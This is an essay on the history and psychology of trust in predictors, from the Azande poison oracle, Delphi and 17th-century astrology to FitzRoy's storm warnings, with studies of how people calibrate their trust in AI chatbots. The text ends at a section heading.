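# How public trust in authoritative predictors rises and collapses, and what that means for AI

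## What it means to trust a predictor

A predictor is a person, institution or system whose statements about what will happen or what is safe guide other people's actions. Examples include priests at oracles, astrologers, weather offices, opinion pollsters, credit-rating agencies, health agencies and, since the early 2020s, AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some predictors are also advisers, meaning they recommend what to do. A weather office acts as a predictor when it forecasts a storm surge, and also as an adviser when it tells people to leave the coast.

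People need predictors because they cannot check most predictions in advance. A sea captain in port cannot see tomorrow's gale, so he has to go by the forecaster's reputation, his memory of earlier forecasts, and what the other captains are doing. These guides are imperfect, and public trust in predictors has often been well above or well below what their accuracy justified. It has also sometimes changed very quickly. Describing those changes requires distinguishing between several things that people ordinarily call "trust".

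### Trust, reliance and reliability

*Reliability* is how often a predictor is right on a given kind of question. The same forecaster may be right nine times in ten about rain tomorrow and do no better than the seasonal average about rain a month from now, so no single figure describes her reliability. Her errors can be *false alarms*, when she warns of an event that doesn't happen, or *misses*, when an event happens without a warning. A forecaster who never warned of avalanches would be right on most days but miss every avalanche.

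*Trust* is a person's belief about a predictor's reliability and good faith. *Reliance* is acting on the predictor's advice, whether or not one trusts it. The distinction comes mainly from engineering psychology, where *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed research on how pilots, ships' crews and factory operators use automatic systems. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Earlier writers had treated trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See class trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, using a scheme from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow.

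The most widely used definition at the time, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, instead makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention. The choice of definition matters when the stakes are high. A patient may think well of a surgeon and still refuse a dangerous operation. Under the 1995 definition her refusal counts as a lack of trust, while under Lee and See's she may trust the surgeon but judge the risk too great.

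According to Lee and See, people base their trust on what an agent does and has done (its performance), how it works (its process), and why someone built it (its purpose). The "good faith" in the definition above belongs mostly to purpose. Lee and See also say that trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because reliance also depends on workload, time pressure, the effort of using the system, and people's confidence in their own judgment.

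A driver in a strange city at night has followed her navigation aid down two wrong streets. She trusts it less now, but she follows the next instruction because she has no map and no better way to find her hotel. In her home town, she would switch it off after the same two errors. A study by Kantowitz and colleagues, which Lee and See cite, found a similar pattern. Errors by a navigation aid reduced reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. Trust also fell further in the familiar city, so trust and reliance move together to some degree.

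*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches reliability on the question at hand. *Over-trust* is trust above what reliability warrants, and *under-trust* is trust below it. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty over-trusted an automatic navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators under-trusted automatic controllers and rejected them when they could have helped. Calibration on average is not enough, because a person can trust a predictor the right amount in general and still misjudge it badly at a critical time. Lee and See add two further properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts a forecaster with a 60% record almost as much as one with a 95% record has poor resolution. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function at a particular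 time, rather than to the system as a whole.

### How researchers measure trust

The most direct way to measure trust is to ask people about it. A careful survey uses many statements because answers to a single question are too noisy. Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) built a multi-statement scale in *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*. They tried fourteen statements on 127 people, interviewed 68 students and teachers, and then surveyed 934 adults, who rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. They kept ten statements, and the answers fell into three related groups, covering the system's capability, its responsiveness to the user, and whether its explanations and sources let people check what it produces.

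Most public polls measure trust crudely. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argued that pollsters' questions push people to average over different judgments. A person might trust a family doctor with a sore throat but not with a heart attack, or a bank with a current account but not with life savings. For a predictor, this average hides whether people would trust it when the stakes are high, which is what we most want to know.

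Even detailed ratings may fail to isolate trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK fifteen AI predictions about whether a skin lesion was cancerous. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy they found it, and how accurate they thought it was, but they barely distinguished between the three. Such ratings probably measure little more than perceived accuracy, which leaves good faith largely unmeasured.

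Another method is to watch what people do, which O'Neill thought was often better evidence than what they say. Britons told pollsters that they distrusted hospital consultants, then got annoyed when their operations were delayed. She argued that where people have options, their choices reveal whether they mean it, since anyone who seriously doubts the tap water can boil it or buy bottled water. She accepted that where people have no choice, their actions are poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. Lai and colleagues similarly caution that people may use a technology because it is convenient, because an employer requires it, or because they have no alternative. O'Neill's test seems sound but coarse. Someone may drink tap water despite some doubts, so the choice shows only that any doubts are too small to justify the effort or expense of avoiding it.

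In the laboratory, psychologists can measure how far advice moves people. A participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If someone guesses that two cities are 400 km apart, hears 600 from an adviser and settles on 460, the weight on the advice is the 60 km they moved divided by the 200 km gap, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. People typically move about 30% of the way, although averaging two independent and equally good guesses would mean moving 50%. One common explanation is that people can see their own reasons but not the adviser's, so a low weight need not mean low trust. The formula is also undefined when the adviser agrees with the first guess, because it divides by zero.

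These methods often give different results for the same people. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation that recorded both attitudes and behaviour, and found that the correlation between the two across people was quite low on average. In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between stated trust and following the AI's recommendation, so stated trust accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. Participants who trusted the system less made more use of the underlying evidence. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

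People can rate a predictor as unreliable and still follow its advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered thirty reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For one group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the wrong answer on each of the first four, and showed the students the right answer every time. These students rated the chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet they followed its advice on 61% of the final questions, which were ones they felt least sure about. In another experiment, the final question was one that each student had answered correctly and confidently, and the always-wrong chatbot persuaded only 21% of them. Nobody lost money by being wrong in either experiment, so people with more at stake might have been more careful.

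Part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, a broad impression of a system, from reliance, which consists of accepting or rejecting particular pieces of advice. Another part comes from motives unrelated to accuracy. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer-science graduate students who thought highly of their teaching assistants but avoided them for fear of looking foolish. They doubted the AI but used it constantly. One who considered it terrible at mathematics said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." The interviews show how this behavior comes about, though the sample is too small to establish how common it is.

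Researchers can seldom choose how to measure trust in historical cases. Systematic opinion polling began only in the 1930s, so the evidence about earlier predictors is mostly a record of what people did. Such evidence can be ambiguous, because a ruler who consulted an astrologer may have believed him or may have wanted his court to see that he had asked.

### Learning from hits and misses

In simple cases, probability theory gives an exact rule for how trust should respond to a predictor's record. Suppose a predictor is either good, and right 95% of the time, or poor, and right 60% of the time, and a person starts with even odds between the two. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, each outcome multiplies the odds that the predictor is good by the probability of that outcome for a good predictor, divided by its probability for a poor one. A correct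 prediction multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58, and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one-eighth.

| Record so far | Odds on "good" | Belief in "good" | Chance that the next prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% | 78% |
| Ten hits | 99 to 1 | 99% | 95% |
| Ten hits, one miss | 12 to 1 | 93% | 92% |
| Ten hits, two misses | 1.5 to 1 | 61% | 81% |
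| Ten hits, three misses | 0.19 to 1 | 16% | 66% |

A sudden fall in trust can be reasonable. The first miss hardly matters, but after the third the predictor is probably poor. Someone who saw only the last two steps might mistake this fall for panic, but it is justified because a good predictor misses three times in a row about once in 8,000 tries, and a poor one about once in 16. Recovery is slower, since the predictor would need fourteen straight hits to bring belief that it is good back to 99%.

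The arithmetic holds only if each miss is a separate piece of evidence. If one faulty instrument caused all three, they count for little more than one miss, and belief should stay near 93%. Whether a particular collapse of trust was justified may depend on whether the misses had a common cause, which people at the time often had no way of knowing.

### Ordinary days and critical moments

Suppose instead that both kinds of predictor are right 99% of the time on ordinary days and differ only on one rare sort of day, when the good kind is right 95% of the time and the poor kind 60%. An ordinary success is now equally likely from either kind, so even after a thousand of them the odds that the predictor is good are still 1 to 1. The chance that it will be right on the rare day is still 78%, while someone who judged it by its everyday record would expect 99%.

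This result depends on the two kinds being exactly alike on ordinary days. If the poor kind were instead right on 98% of them, a thousand ordinary days with 990 hits and ten misses would raise belief in "good" to about 96%. So everyday success is evidence about rare days to the extent that the same skill produces success on both. Often it does, but a person needs a separate reason to think so, such as an understanding of how the predictor works or a test under the rare conditions, because the everyday record cannot provide one. Lee and See describe a psychological counterpart, in which trust that rests mainly on rules about normal operation may collapse in an abnormal situation, when the usual assurances no longer hold.

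A *critical moment* is a decision with large, hard-to-reverse effects that someone must make before they can check the advice. Such decisions can be common. Surgeons, for example, make irreversible cuts every week and build up a record on that kind of question. The difficulty is greatest when the decision is also unusual, as when a government must decide whether to evacuate a city. In the example, a hit on the rare day would raise belief in "good" from 50% to 61% and a miss would lower it to 11%, but only after the decision had been made.

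The example also assumes, generously, that the person has a complete record and judges it for themselves. *Feedback*, which means learning afterwards whether the advice was right, often comes late or never. If officials strengthen a dyke after a flood warning and the town stays dry, nobody finds out whether the warning was correct. Many people do not consult the record. In a *cascade*, they copy earlier people's choices and ignore their own evidence, so a crowd of thousands may reflect the judgment of the first few.

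For any predictor in the historical record, we want to know how accurate it was and on what kinds of questions. We also want to know who trusted it, what changed their minds, and whether the evidence they had at the time justified the change.

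## Oracles and astrologers: predictors that survived their failures

Some predictors have kept people's trust for centuries without visible skill at the questions people asked them. The best-documented case is the poison oracle of the Azande, a people of central Africa. The British anthropologist Evans-Pritchard lived among them for long periods between 1926 and 1930. He reported in *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) that they blamed witchcraft for almost any misfortune unless incompetence or a broken rule plainly explained it. So a man whose wife fell ill would ask the oracle which neighbour was bewitching her.

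### The Azande poison oracle

Evans-Pritchard describes the procedure in *Bruxaria, oráculos e magia*, the Portuguese version of his abridged book. Early in the morning a few married men took a basket of chickens to a hidden spot beyond the gardens. Anyone who came near the poison had to avoid sex, fish, elephant meat and certain vegetables for several days beforehand. An operator wetted poison from a forest creeper and squeezed it into a bird's beak. A questioner addressed the poison inside the bird for several minutes, setting out the facts as he would before a chief, and told it to kill the bird if one answer was true and spare it if the other was.

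The questioner used a second bird to check the verdict from the first. For example, if he had told the poison to kill the first bird if a man was guilty of adultery, and the bird died, he then told the poison to spare the second bird if that verdict was true. The verdict stood only if one bird died and the other lived. If both died or both lived, he had to ask again on another occasion. The Azande often saved poison by using only one bird, but they insisted on two for questions about relations between people, especially legal ones.

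This check tests whether the oracle agrees with itself, not whether it is right. Suppose the poison kills any bird with probability *p*, whatever the question. The chance of a confirmed "guilty" (first bird dies, second lives) is *p*(1 − *p*), and the chance of a confirmed "innocent" (first lives, second dies) is (1 − *p*)*p*. These are equal however strong the poison is, so a confirmed verdict is exactly as informative as a fair coin toss. The economist Leeson (2014) reports in *Oracles* that of 49 tests Evans-Pritchard watched, 22 killed the bird and 27 spared it. At that rate, about half of all double tests would end in contradiction.

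The Azande noticed the contradictions and had explanations ready. Polanyi (1952), in *The Stability of Beliefs*, counts eight such explanations in Evans-Pritchard's book. Someone might have gathered the wrong kind of poison or broken a taboo, or the owners of the forest might have spoiled the creeper in anger. Witchcraft could also corrupt the poison. In one session Evans-Pritchard attended, the men asked whether a man named Bamina would die if he moved to another settlement. The first bird indicated that he would not, and the second that he would. One man suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who had sat for hours hearing cases. Another thought it had foreseen some grave misfortune short of death and was warning Bamina. The men took the results as a bad omen and began to discuss who was threatening him.

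The Azande tested new poison and threw it away if it killed every bird or none. They also compared verdicts with later events to some extent, and they considered some princes' poison more reliable than others'. So their trust varied from oracle to oracle, but they kept trusting the method. They had no interest in giving a bird the poison without the speech, an experiment that might have shaken that trust. When Evans-Pritchard asked what would happen, they told him that nobody would waste good poison on that.

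### Why the excuses worked

Excuses can be reasonable, as when one faulty instrument explains several misses. But someone who blames spoiled poison for one wrong answer ought to be less sure of the next, since the poison used for that answer may be spoiled too. An excuse that protects a predictor's record without lowering confidence in its next prediction leads to too much trust, and the Azande seem to have used many of their excuses this way.

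Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave three reasons why such beliefs are stable. People meet objections one at a time and answer each with the beliefs that are not in question at that moment. The system also has extra explanations in reserve for awkward cases. Finally, a rival idea, such as natural poisoning, needs many supporting examples before it makes sense, and people dismiss each example because they don't yet have the idea. Polanyi thought that science had the same features. He rejected the oracle because he accepted a different account of the world, and he did not think a general habit of doubt could have refuted it.

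Others have doubted that the Azande were reasoning badly at all. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) argues that an experiment is informative only if the forces behind events act with mechanical regularity. If events depend on spirits and powers that may or may not respond, one failure shows little about them. This explains why the Azande felt no need to test the oracle, but it doesn't make the oracle reliable.

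Leeson argues that the oracle was useful even though its answers were random. Suppose two offended neighbours can each insist on an apology or give one. If only one apologises, that neighbour gets 0 and the other gains 2. If both apologise, each gains 1, and if both insist, each loses 3. Without a way to coordinate, the balanced strategy is for each to insist a quarter of the time, which earns each 0.75 on average. If both obey a random verdict about who should apologise, they never clash, and each earns 1 on average. The neighbours benefit only if they obey the verdict, whether or not they believe it.

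Leeson's argument works for petty quarrels, where settling the dispute matters more than who was right. It doesn't work for Bamina, who needed to know where he would be safe. It also doesn't work for a woman accused of adultery on the evidence of two chickens, since women could not normally consult the oracle themselves. Evans-Pritchard relied on the oracle without trusting it. Although he did not believe in it, he kept a supply of poison, ran his own household by its verdicts, and found this as satisfactory as any other method he knew.

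### Delphi and the ambiguous answer

An ambiguous prediction needs fewer excuses afterwards. The Greek historian Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BC, tells how Croesus, king of Lydia in what is now western Turkey, wondered whether to attack Persia. Croesus first tested several oracles by sending messengers to ask, on the hundredth day after they set out, what he was doing at that moment. He was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze cauldron, and the priestess at Delphi got it right. Croesus sent Delphi a fortune in gold and asked about the war. The priestess replied that if he attacked, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked in about 547 BC and destroyed his own empire. When he complained, the priestess answered that he should have asked which empire she meant, and Croesus accepted that the fault was his.

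In the story, Croesus acts as a careful person might and still goes wrong. He tests the oracle on a question whose answer he knows, then relies on it at a critical moment for a very different one. Even a perfect answer about the cauldron would be weak evidence that the oracle could predict the outcome of a war.

The story may not be true. Herodotus wrote about a century later, and Delphi's priests benefited from a version that cleared the oracle. The classicist Joseph Fontenrose concluded in *The Delphic Oracle* (1978) that the famous ambiguous answers were mostly legend and the well-attested ones were mostly plain rulings on religious matters. So the story is better evidence of how Greeks explained away a failed oracle than of what the priestess told a king.

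### The flood of 1524

Astrologers sometimes named a date, which made a failed prediction harder to explain away. In 1499 the German astronomers Johannes Stöffler and Jakob Pflaum published an almanac that listed an unusual number of planetary conjunctions for February 1524, most of them in Pisces, a water sign. Stöffler and Pflaum expected great changes in the world. Later writers turned this into a prediction of a second Flood, and printers spread it across Europe.

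Many people acted on the prediction of a flood in February 1524. According to History Today's *Bad Omens*, hundreds of Londoners gathered by the Thames on the morning of 1 February. Some had stocked their houses with food, bought boats or moved to higher ground. Nobles left Rome for the mountains, several German cities strengthened their walls, and landowners around Vienna sold low-lying fields at a loss. A politician in Toulouse reportedly had an ark built on a mountain.

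The great flood never came. Stöffler had protested in print in 1523 that he had never predicted one, and the almanac had not explicitly done so. Other astrologers had argued beforehand that the conjunctions meant only heavy rain in some places. Defenders of astrology could then connect the planets with a real disaster, the German Peasants' War, which began later in 1524. Europeans went on consulting astrologers for more than a century.

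### Black Monday, 29 March 1652

The eclipse of 1652 is easier to follow, because the predictions and the mockery both survive in print. William Lilly was the best-known astrologer in England, and Nicholas Culpeper was a herbalist who also published almanacs. Both knew that the moon would cover the sun on the morning of Monday 29 March, and they published separate pamphlets on what would follow. The Collation's *Black Monday*, an article from the Folger Shakespeare Library, quotes them at length. Lilly predicted Dutch treachery, disputes over fishing rights, poverty in Scotland, shipwrecks, and for the Pope "danger either of death, or some private misfortune". Culpeper predicted plague, massacres and the fall of most European governments. Many people took the sun as a symbol of the monarch, as Claasen and Lanni explain in *Black Monday, 1652*, and the English had beheaded their king only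 three years before.

What people did beforehand is less certain. The fullest description is in *The Astrologers Bugbear*, a pamphlet by L. P. from the same year, whose printer's name is "Francis Coles" spelled backwards. It describes Londoners who shut their shops, stayed in bed until two in the afternoon without dinner, or bought a quack's "antidote" against the eclipse. In the country, ploughmen and travellers stayed at home, and one bride refused to go to church and lost her husband. L. P. was writing to ridicule astrologers and their customers, so the bride may be a joke. The shut shops are more believable, and L. P. adds that other Londoners went about their business as usual.

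The eclipse was total over Scotland and part of Ireland but only partial in London, where the day was clear and it stayed light enough to read indoors. Barely a week later an anonymous pamphlet, *Black Munday turn'd white*, attacked Lilly for having promised the city "an Egyptian darkness". It also pointed out that the astrologers could work out the time of an eclipse but could not tell whether the day would be clear or cloudy. Astronomers had become very good at timing eclipses, and anyone who saw one arrive on schedule might easily trust the forecast of plague printed beside it, though the two forecasts depended on different skills.

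Culpeper defended himself in advance, writing that a few years would show whether he was right and that anyone who criticised him sooner would only reveal their own folly. He died in January 1654, before those years were up. Lilly's list of predictions was so long and vague that some of it was bound to come true. English and Dutch fleets began fighting in May 1652, less than two months after the eclipse. Relations were already bad, so predicting this took little foresight, but a believer could count it as a success.

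Lilly kept publishing his almanac every year until his death in 1681. In 1666, fourteen years after Black Monday, members of Parliament still thought it worth asking him about the Great Fire of London. A House of Commons committee summoned him because a picture in one of his pamphlets from 1651 seemed to show the city burning. He told them that he had not known the year in which the fire would happen.

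### Why astrology lost its standing

Educated English people had mostly stopped treating astrology as a serious art by about 1700. Failed forecasts don't explain the timing of this decline. The failures of 1524 and 1652 were very public, yet English printers were selling about 400,000 almanacs a year in the 1660s. The historian Keith Thomas, in *Religion and the Decline of Magic* (1971), compared astrology with the Azande oracle. A client who got a bad forecast blamed the astrologer and went to a better one, so individual errors did not discredit astrology itself.

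Thomas traces astrology's decline to a change in how educated people pictured the universe. Astrology made sense while people believed that the heavens were made of a purer substance and ruled the earth below. Once the new astronomy and physics had shown that the heavens and the earth shared the same matter and laws, it was hard to see how Saturn could spoil a harvest. A 1715 sermon by the Baptist minister Joseph Burroughs, quoted in The Collation, fits this view. Burroughs argued partly from religion and partly from the claim that the sun and moon cannot "do us any Mischief of themselves".

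Later historians have complicated the story of astrology's decline. Patrick Curry, in *Prophecy and Power* (1989), stressed politics and class. After the monarchy returned in 1660, the upper classes associated astrology with the popular prophets of the Civil War, among them Lilly, who had written for Parliament's side. Ordinary readers kept buying astrological almanacs, and by the late 1760s one of them, *Vox Stellarum*, was selling more than 100,000 copies a year. Michael Hunter, in *The Decline of Magic* (2020), attributed scepticism about magic more to freethinkers and coffee-house wits than to the Royal Society, whose members largely avoided the subject in public. Ridicule also played a part. In 1708 Jonathan Swift, under a false name, predicted the death of the almanac-maker John Partridge, then announced that Partridge had died, while Partridge protested that he was alive.

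I think the persistence of popular astrology is the strongest evidence that failed forecasts alone don't explain why people lost trust in it. Farmers and gentlemen saw the same failures, but only the gentlemen gave astrology up, because the two groups already held different beliefs about the world and wanted to resemble different people. Failures probably mattered more once people had another account of nature, because they could then take a failed forecast as a sign that the whole method was unsound. This is what we would expect from Polanyi's third reason.

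### Believers after a failed prophecy

The most famous study of trust after a failed prediction concerns a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She believed extraterrestrials had told her in messages that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter secretly joined the group, along with paid observers, and described it in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956).

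They were testing an idea that Festinger soon developed into the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. They expected that believers who had given up a great deal and had each other's support would keep their faith after a clear failure and try harder to convert others. The book describes this outcome. The saucers don't come, and early that morning Martin receives a message that the group has spread so much light that God has cancelled the flood. Followers who had avoided reporters now telephone them with the news.

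In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), the independent scholar Kelly used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that this account is false. The group had been recruiting for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a physician and Martin's leading follower, published her prophecy in a UFO magazine in September and October 1954, and the researchers' notes describe him and others working hard to convert visiting teenagers. The researchers also influenced the group. Riecken let members treat him as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the critical night he pressed them to admit failure, then returned to the house and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that. The group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she had never really expected a physical rescue.

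Kelly's evidence on recruitment and interference is strong, and either would be enough to keep the book from proving its theory. The evidence on lost belief is more mixed. Kelly accepts that members held to the new message for some days, and found no record that Laughead or his wife ever recanted. Martin's 1955 remark can be read as a retreat, but like the reply to Croesus, it reinterprets the prediction. She and the Laugheads stopped believing in the flood but still believed in messages from space. Kelly answers that the book's claim was about this particular prophecy, so a general belief in aliens should not count as support for it.

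The evidence from other cases is mixed. Studies of a Baha'i group and of Jehovah's Witnesses found less conviction or less recruiting after a failed date. In reviews of such cases, J. Gordon Melton (1985) and Lorne Dawson (1999) concluded that many religious groups survive failed predictions. Kelly replies that scholars find surviving groups more easily than ones that died out, and that some of the survivors on these lists had in fact collapsed. The Jehovah's Witnesses did survive several failed dates, though. A large organisation that offers its members much besides predictions probably has a better chance of surviving than a small group like the few dozen people who were waiting for a flying saucer.

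Martin went on relaying messages under the name Sister Thedra, to a new audience of students in California and the Southwest. After her death, her followers published twenty-four volumes of her teachings, which contain no description or defense of the 1954 prediction.

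## Weather forecasting: stopped as unscientific in 1866, trusted today

In the 1860s, while almanacs still carried weather predictions based on the planets, the British government began issuing forecasts based on barometers and telegraph messages. The wreck of the *Royal Charter* prompted the forecasts. In October 1859 a storm drove the modern iron ship, on its way home from Australia, onto the coast of Anglesey in Wales, and nearly everyone aboard died. The storm killed about 800 people in total and sank 133 ships, according to the Met Office's *150th anniversary of the Shipping Forecast*.

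Robert FitzRoy, who ran the Meteorological Department of the Board of Trade, studied the wreck and concluded that a warning could have prevented it. The government had set up his department in 1854 to collect weather records from ships, not to predict the weather. In June 1860 the Board, the ministry responsible for merchant shipping, gave him permission to warn ships of storms.

### How a storm warning worked

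*The History of the British Meteorological Office to 1905* (Burton, 1989) gives the fullest account of the system. Within three months FitzRoy had instruments at thirteen coastal stations. Telegraph clerks, whose only training was a printed list of instructions, read them and wired the results to London. An inspector who toured the stations in 1867 found thermometers under railway-station roofs and one caked in lime.

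FitzRoy thought Britain's weather came from two competing currents of air, a warm, moist one from the south-west and a cold, dry one from the north-east. In his model, storms were eddies between the two currents, and the whole pattern drifted east. If the barometer fell sharply at Valentia, on the west coast of Ireland, he could expect storms further east a day or two later. He then telegraphed the ports at risk, and the coastguard hoisted a signal on a mast. A cone pointing up meant a gale from the north, and a cone pointing down meant one from the south. A drum meant gales from several directions in turn, and a drum with a cone meant an especially heavy gale. The shapes looked the same from every side, so crews could read them from any direction. Each warning covered the next 72 hours.

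FitzRoy sent his first storm warnings on 6 February 1861. By his account, a fleet at Shields in north-east England ignored them, and the storm wrecked many of its ships. That August he went beyond his permission and began sending daily forecasts to the newspapers. They covered two days and gave the expected wind for each stretch of coast, with a word or two on the weather, such as "moderate; showery". He chose the word "forecast" because he didn't want people to mistake his opinions for prophecies.

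### Who trusted FitzRoy, and who didn't

Sailors who used the storm warnings overwhelmingly valued them, according to Burton. FitzRoy sorted his critics into scientists who disliked his methods, businessmen who hoped to sell weather information themselves, and shipowners who lost money when captains stayed in harbour. This description was self-interested, but some evidence supports it. The meteorologist James Glaisher did try to launch a company selling daily weather maps in 1863. If shipowners did complain, some captains must have been obeying the signals.

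Some rivals, who used the moon and planets to predict the weather months or years ahead, hardly counted FitzRoy's two-day predictions as forecasting. In 1863 false storm warnings, possibly from one of these rivals, alarmed people in Portugal and Gibraltar, who blamed FitzRoy. Members of Parliament joked that his forecasts, like the speeches ministers wrote for the Queen, could be read in a hundred ways.

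FitzRoy defended himself in *Forecasts of Weather*, an article for the lifeboat service's journal. "Certainty is not yet attainable," he wrote, but he thought a fair probability was. He admitted that he had sometimes warned too late or without need. One reason was that most telegraph stations closed on Sundays. Another was that the Board of Trade had begun checking the result of every signal, which made him hesitate to issue one that might be recorded as a failure. These checks may therefore have left some sailors without a warning.

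FitzRoy killed himself on 30 April 1865. He had money troubles, failing health and a history of depression, and Burton doubts that any single cause, including the attacks on his forecasts, explains his death. His deputy, Thomas Babington, who had been doing most of the forecasting since late 1864, kept the service going.

### How often the warnings were right

On 19 July 1867 William Sykes, the MP for Aberdeen, read the official results to the House of Commons. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, gives these figures:

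| Year | Warnings | Storm followed | Wind direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1862–63 | 160 | 81% | not given |
| 1863–64 | 125 | 68% | 52% |
| 1864–65 | 129 | 75% | 34% |
| All three years | 414 | 75% | 38% |

The 75% is less impressive than it looks. A minister, Stephen Cave, pointed out that officials had counted a warning as successful if a gale came within two or three days. In a stormy month, one might well have come anyway. Sykes did not say how often a gale would follow a day chosen at random, or how many gales came without a warning, and nobody could judge FitzRoy's skill without both numbers. The 38% for direction looks worse still, because the cones distinguished only between the northern and southern halves of the compass. If it is a share of all warnings, FitzRoy got the direction right in about half of the storms that followed a warning, roughly what he would have achieved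 by tossing a coin.

The score also depended heavily on how officials counted. If FitzRoy warned a stretch of coast with nine observers, and one recorded a gale while the other eight recorded winds just below gale force, the official method counted one success and eight failures, or 11%. A modern forecaster would treat the coast as one sea area and count one success out of one. Burton counted the warnings for December 1863 both ways. The official method gave 236 successes out of 387, or 61%, and counting by sea area gave 68 out of 76, or 89%. The observers were also on land, where friction slows the wind, so some gales at sea probably went unrecorded.

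### What the Galton Report recommended

After FitzRoy's death the Board of Trade set up a committee of three to review his department, chaired by Francis Galton, a scientist who had published his own methods of mapping the weather. In its April 1866 report, the committee complained that FitzRoy had neglected the ocean records his department was meant to collect, and that he had forecast without any rules he could write down and teach to someone else.

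Galton also tried to show that FitzRoy's rules of thumb could not work. He reckoned that if a forecast used three rules, each right 80% of the time, it would be right only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the time. By this calculation, each added rule makes a forecast less reliable. This holds if the forecast fails whenever any one rule fails. But if the rules are separate signs that all point to a gale, each one makes a gale more likely. Starting from even odds, each sign multiplies the odds of a gale by 4, so three independent signs make the odds 64 to 1, or a 98% chance. Real weather signs overlap, so the true figure is somewhere between 51% and 98%.

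Galton's committee recommended ending the daily newspaper forecasts but keeping the storm warnings. It thought the forecasts generally inaccurate and saw no evidence that they were useful, and the last one appeared on 28 May 1866. It found the storm warnings fairly successful, called them "far too important, too popular" to abandon, and recommended that they continue without a wind direction. Hansard records a minister giving Parliament the same summary that July. The committee added that if its whole programme proved too expensive, the attempts to foretell the weather should be postponed. Even so, the usual version of the story is that the report abolished the warnings, and the Met Office, the successor to FitzRoy's department, writes in its online history that the report called for an end to "all forecasting activities".

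The warnings stopped because the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, declined to oversee them. Malcolm Walker, a historian of the Met Office, sets out the correspondence in the Royal Meteorological Society's *History Group Newsletter* (2015). The government had asked the Royal Society to supervise the whole department. On 27 October 1866 the Society agreed to oversee the observations but not the storm warnings, which rested on "rules mainly empirical". It suggested that a scientific body might take on the warnings in a few years, and that the government should decide what to do until then. The Treasury wanted a very strong case before it would pay for them, and the Board of Trade suspended the service from 7 December, with eight days' notice. Babington resigned the same day. In February 1867 the minister Stafford Northcote told the Commons that if the Royal Society was not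 prepared to prophesy, the Board of Trade could hardly be expected to.

### Protest and return

Protests began within days. Joseph Baxendell, a secretary of the Manchester Literary and Philosophical Society, argued that people often rely on rules they can't fully explain, such as those for the strength of metals. Parliament received 28 petitions with 1,744 signatures. In June 1867, the new committee that the Royal Society had appointed to run the department offered to telegraph news of storms already in progress to any port that would pay half the cost. Sykes called it a mockery to ask fishermen to pay.

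Government pressure then forced the committee to restore a signal service on 30 November 1867, and the first signals went up the following January. The committee still refused to predict. Under its rules the drum meant only that a disturbance somewhere might reach the port, and ministers told Parliament in 1870 that it "does not imply any prophecy of wind or weather". Sailors had to read the details at the telegraph office and work out for themselves where the storm was heading. Proper warnings came back in March 1874, and daily public forecasts in April 1879.

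It is hard to tell how many people died because of the gap. On and near British coasts, 1,333 people died in shipwrecks in 1867, against an average of about 750 a year in the other nine years from 1861 to 1870. Rescuers also saved more people in 1867 than in any other year of the decade, so the weather may have been worse. Burton treats the figures cautiously because they come from a single year.

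A small group of experts stopped trusting the storm warnings, but the people who used the warnings wanted them back. Other scientists also supported the warnings. The astronomer John Herschel had done so from the start, and in 1867 a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Dundee voted unanimously to restore them. The users did not defend everything FitzRoy had done, however. Sykes himself agreed that the daily forecasts should stop.

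Another difference was that sailors cared whether a gale came, while the Royal Society cared whether anyone understood why. In Lee and See's terms, the sailors based their trust on performance and the Society based its trust on process. The Society's worry was reasonable, because a skill that only FitzRoy had would have died with him. Thomas Milner Gibson, a former head of the Board of Trade, told Parliament that nobody had established that others could carry on FitzRoy's system. The record suggests that others could. In 1864–65, when Babington took over much of the work, the warnings were right 75% of the time, no worse than the year before. In 1887 Robert Scott, who ran the restored service, said that its principles were mainly the same as FitzRoy's.

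### How forecasters earned trust

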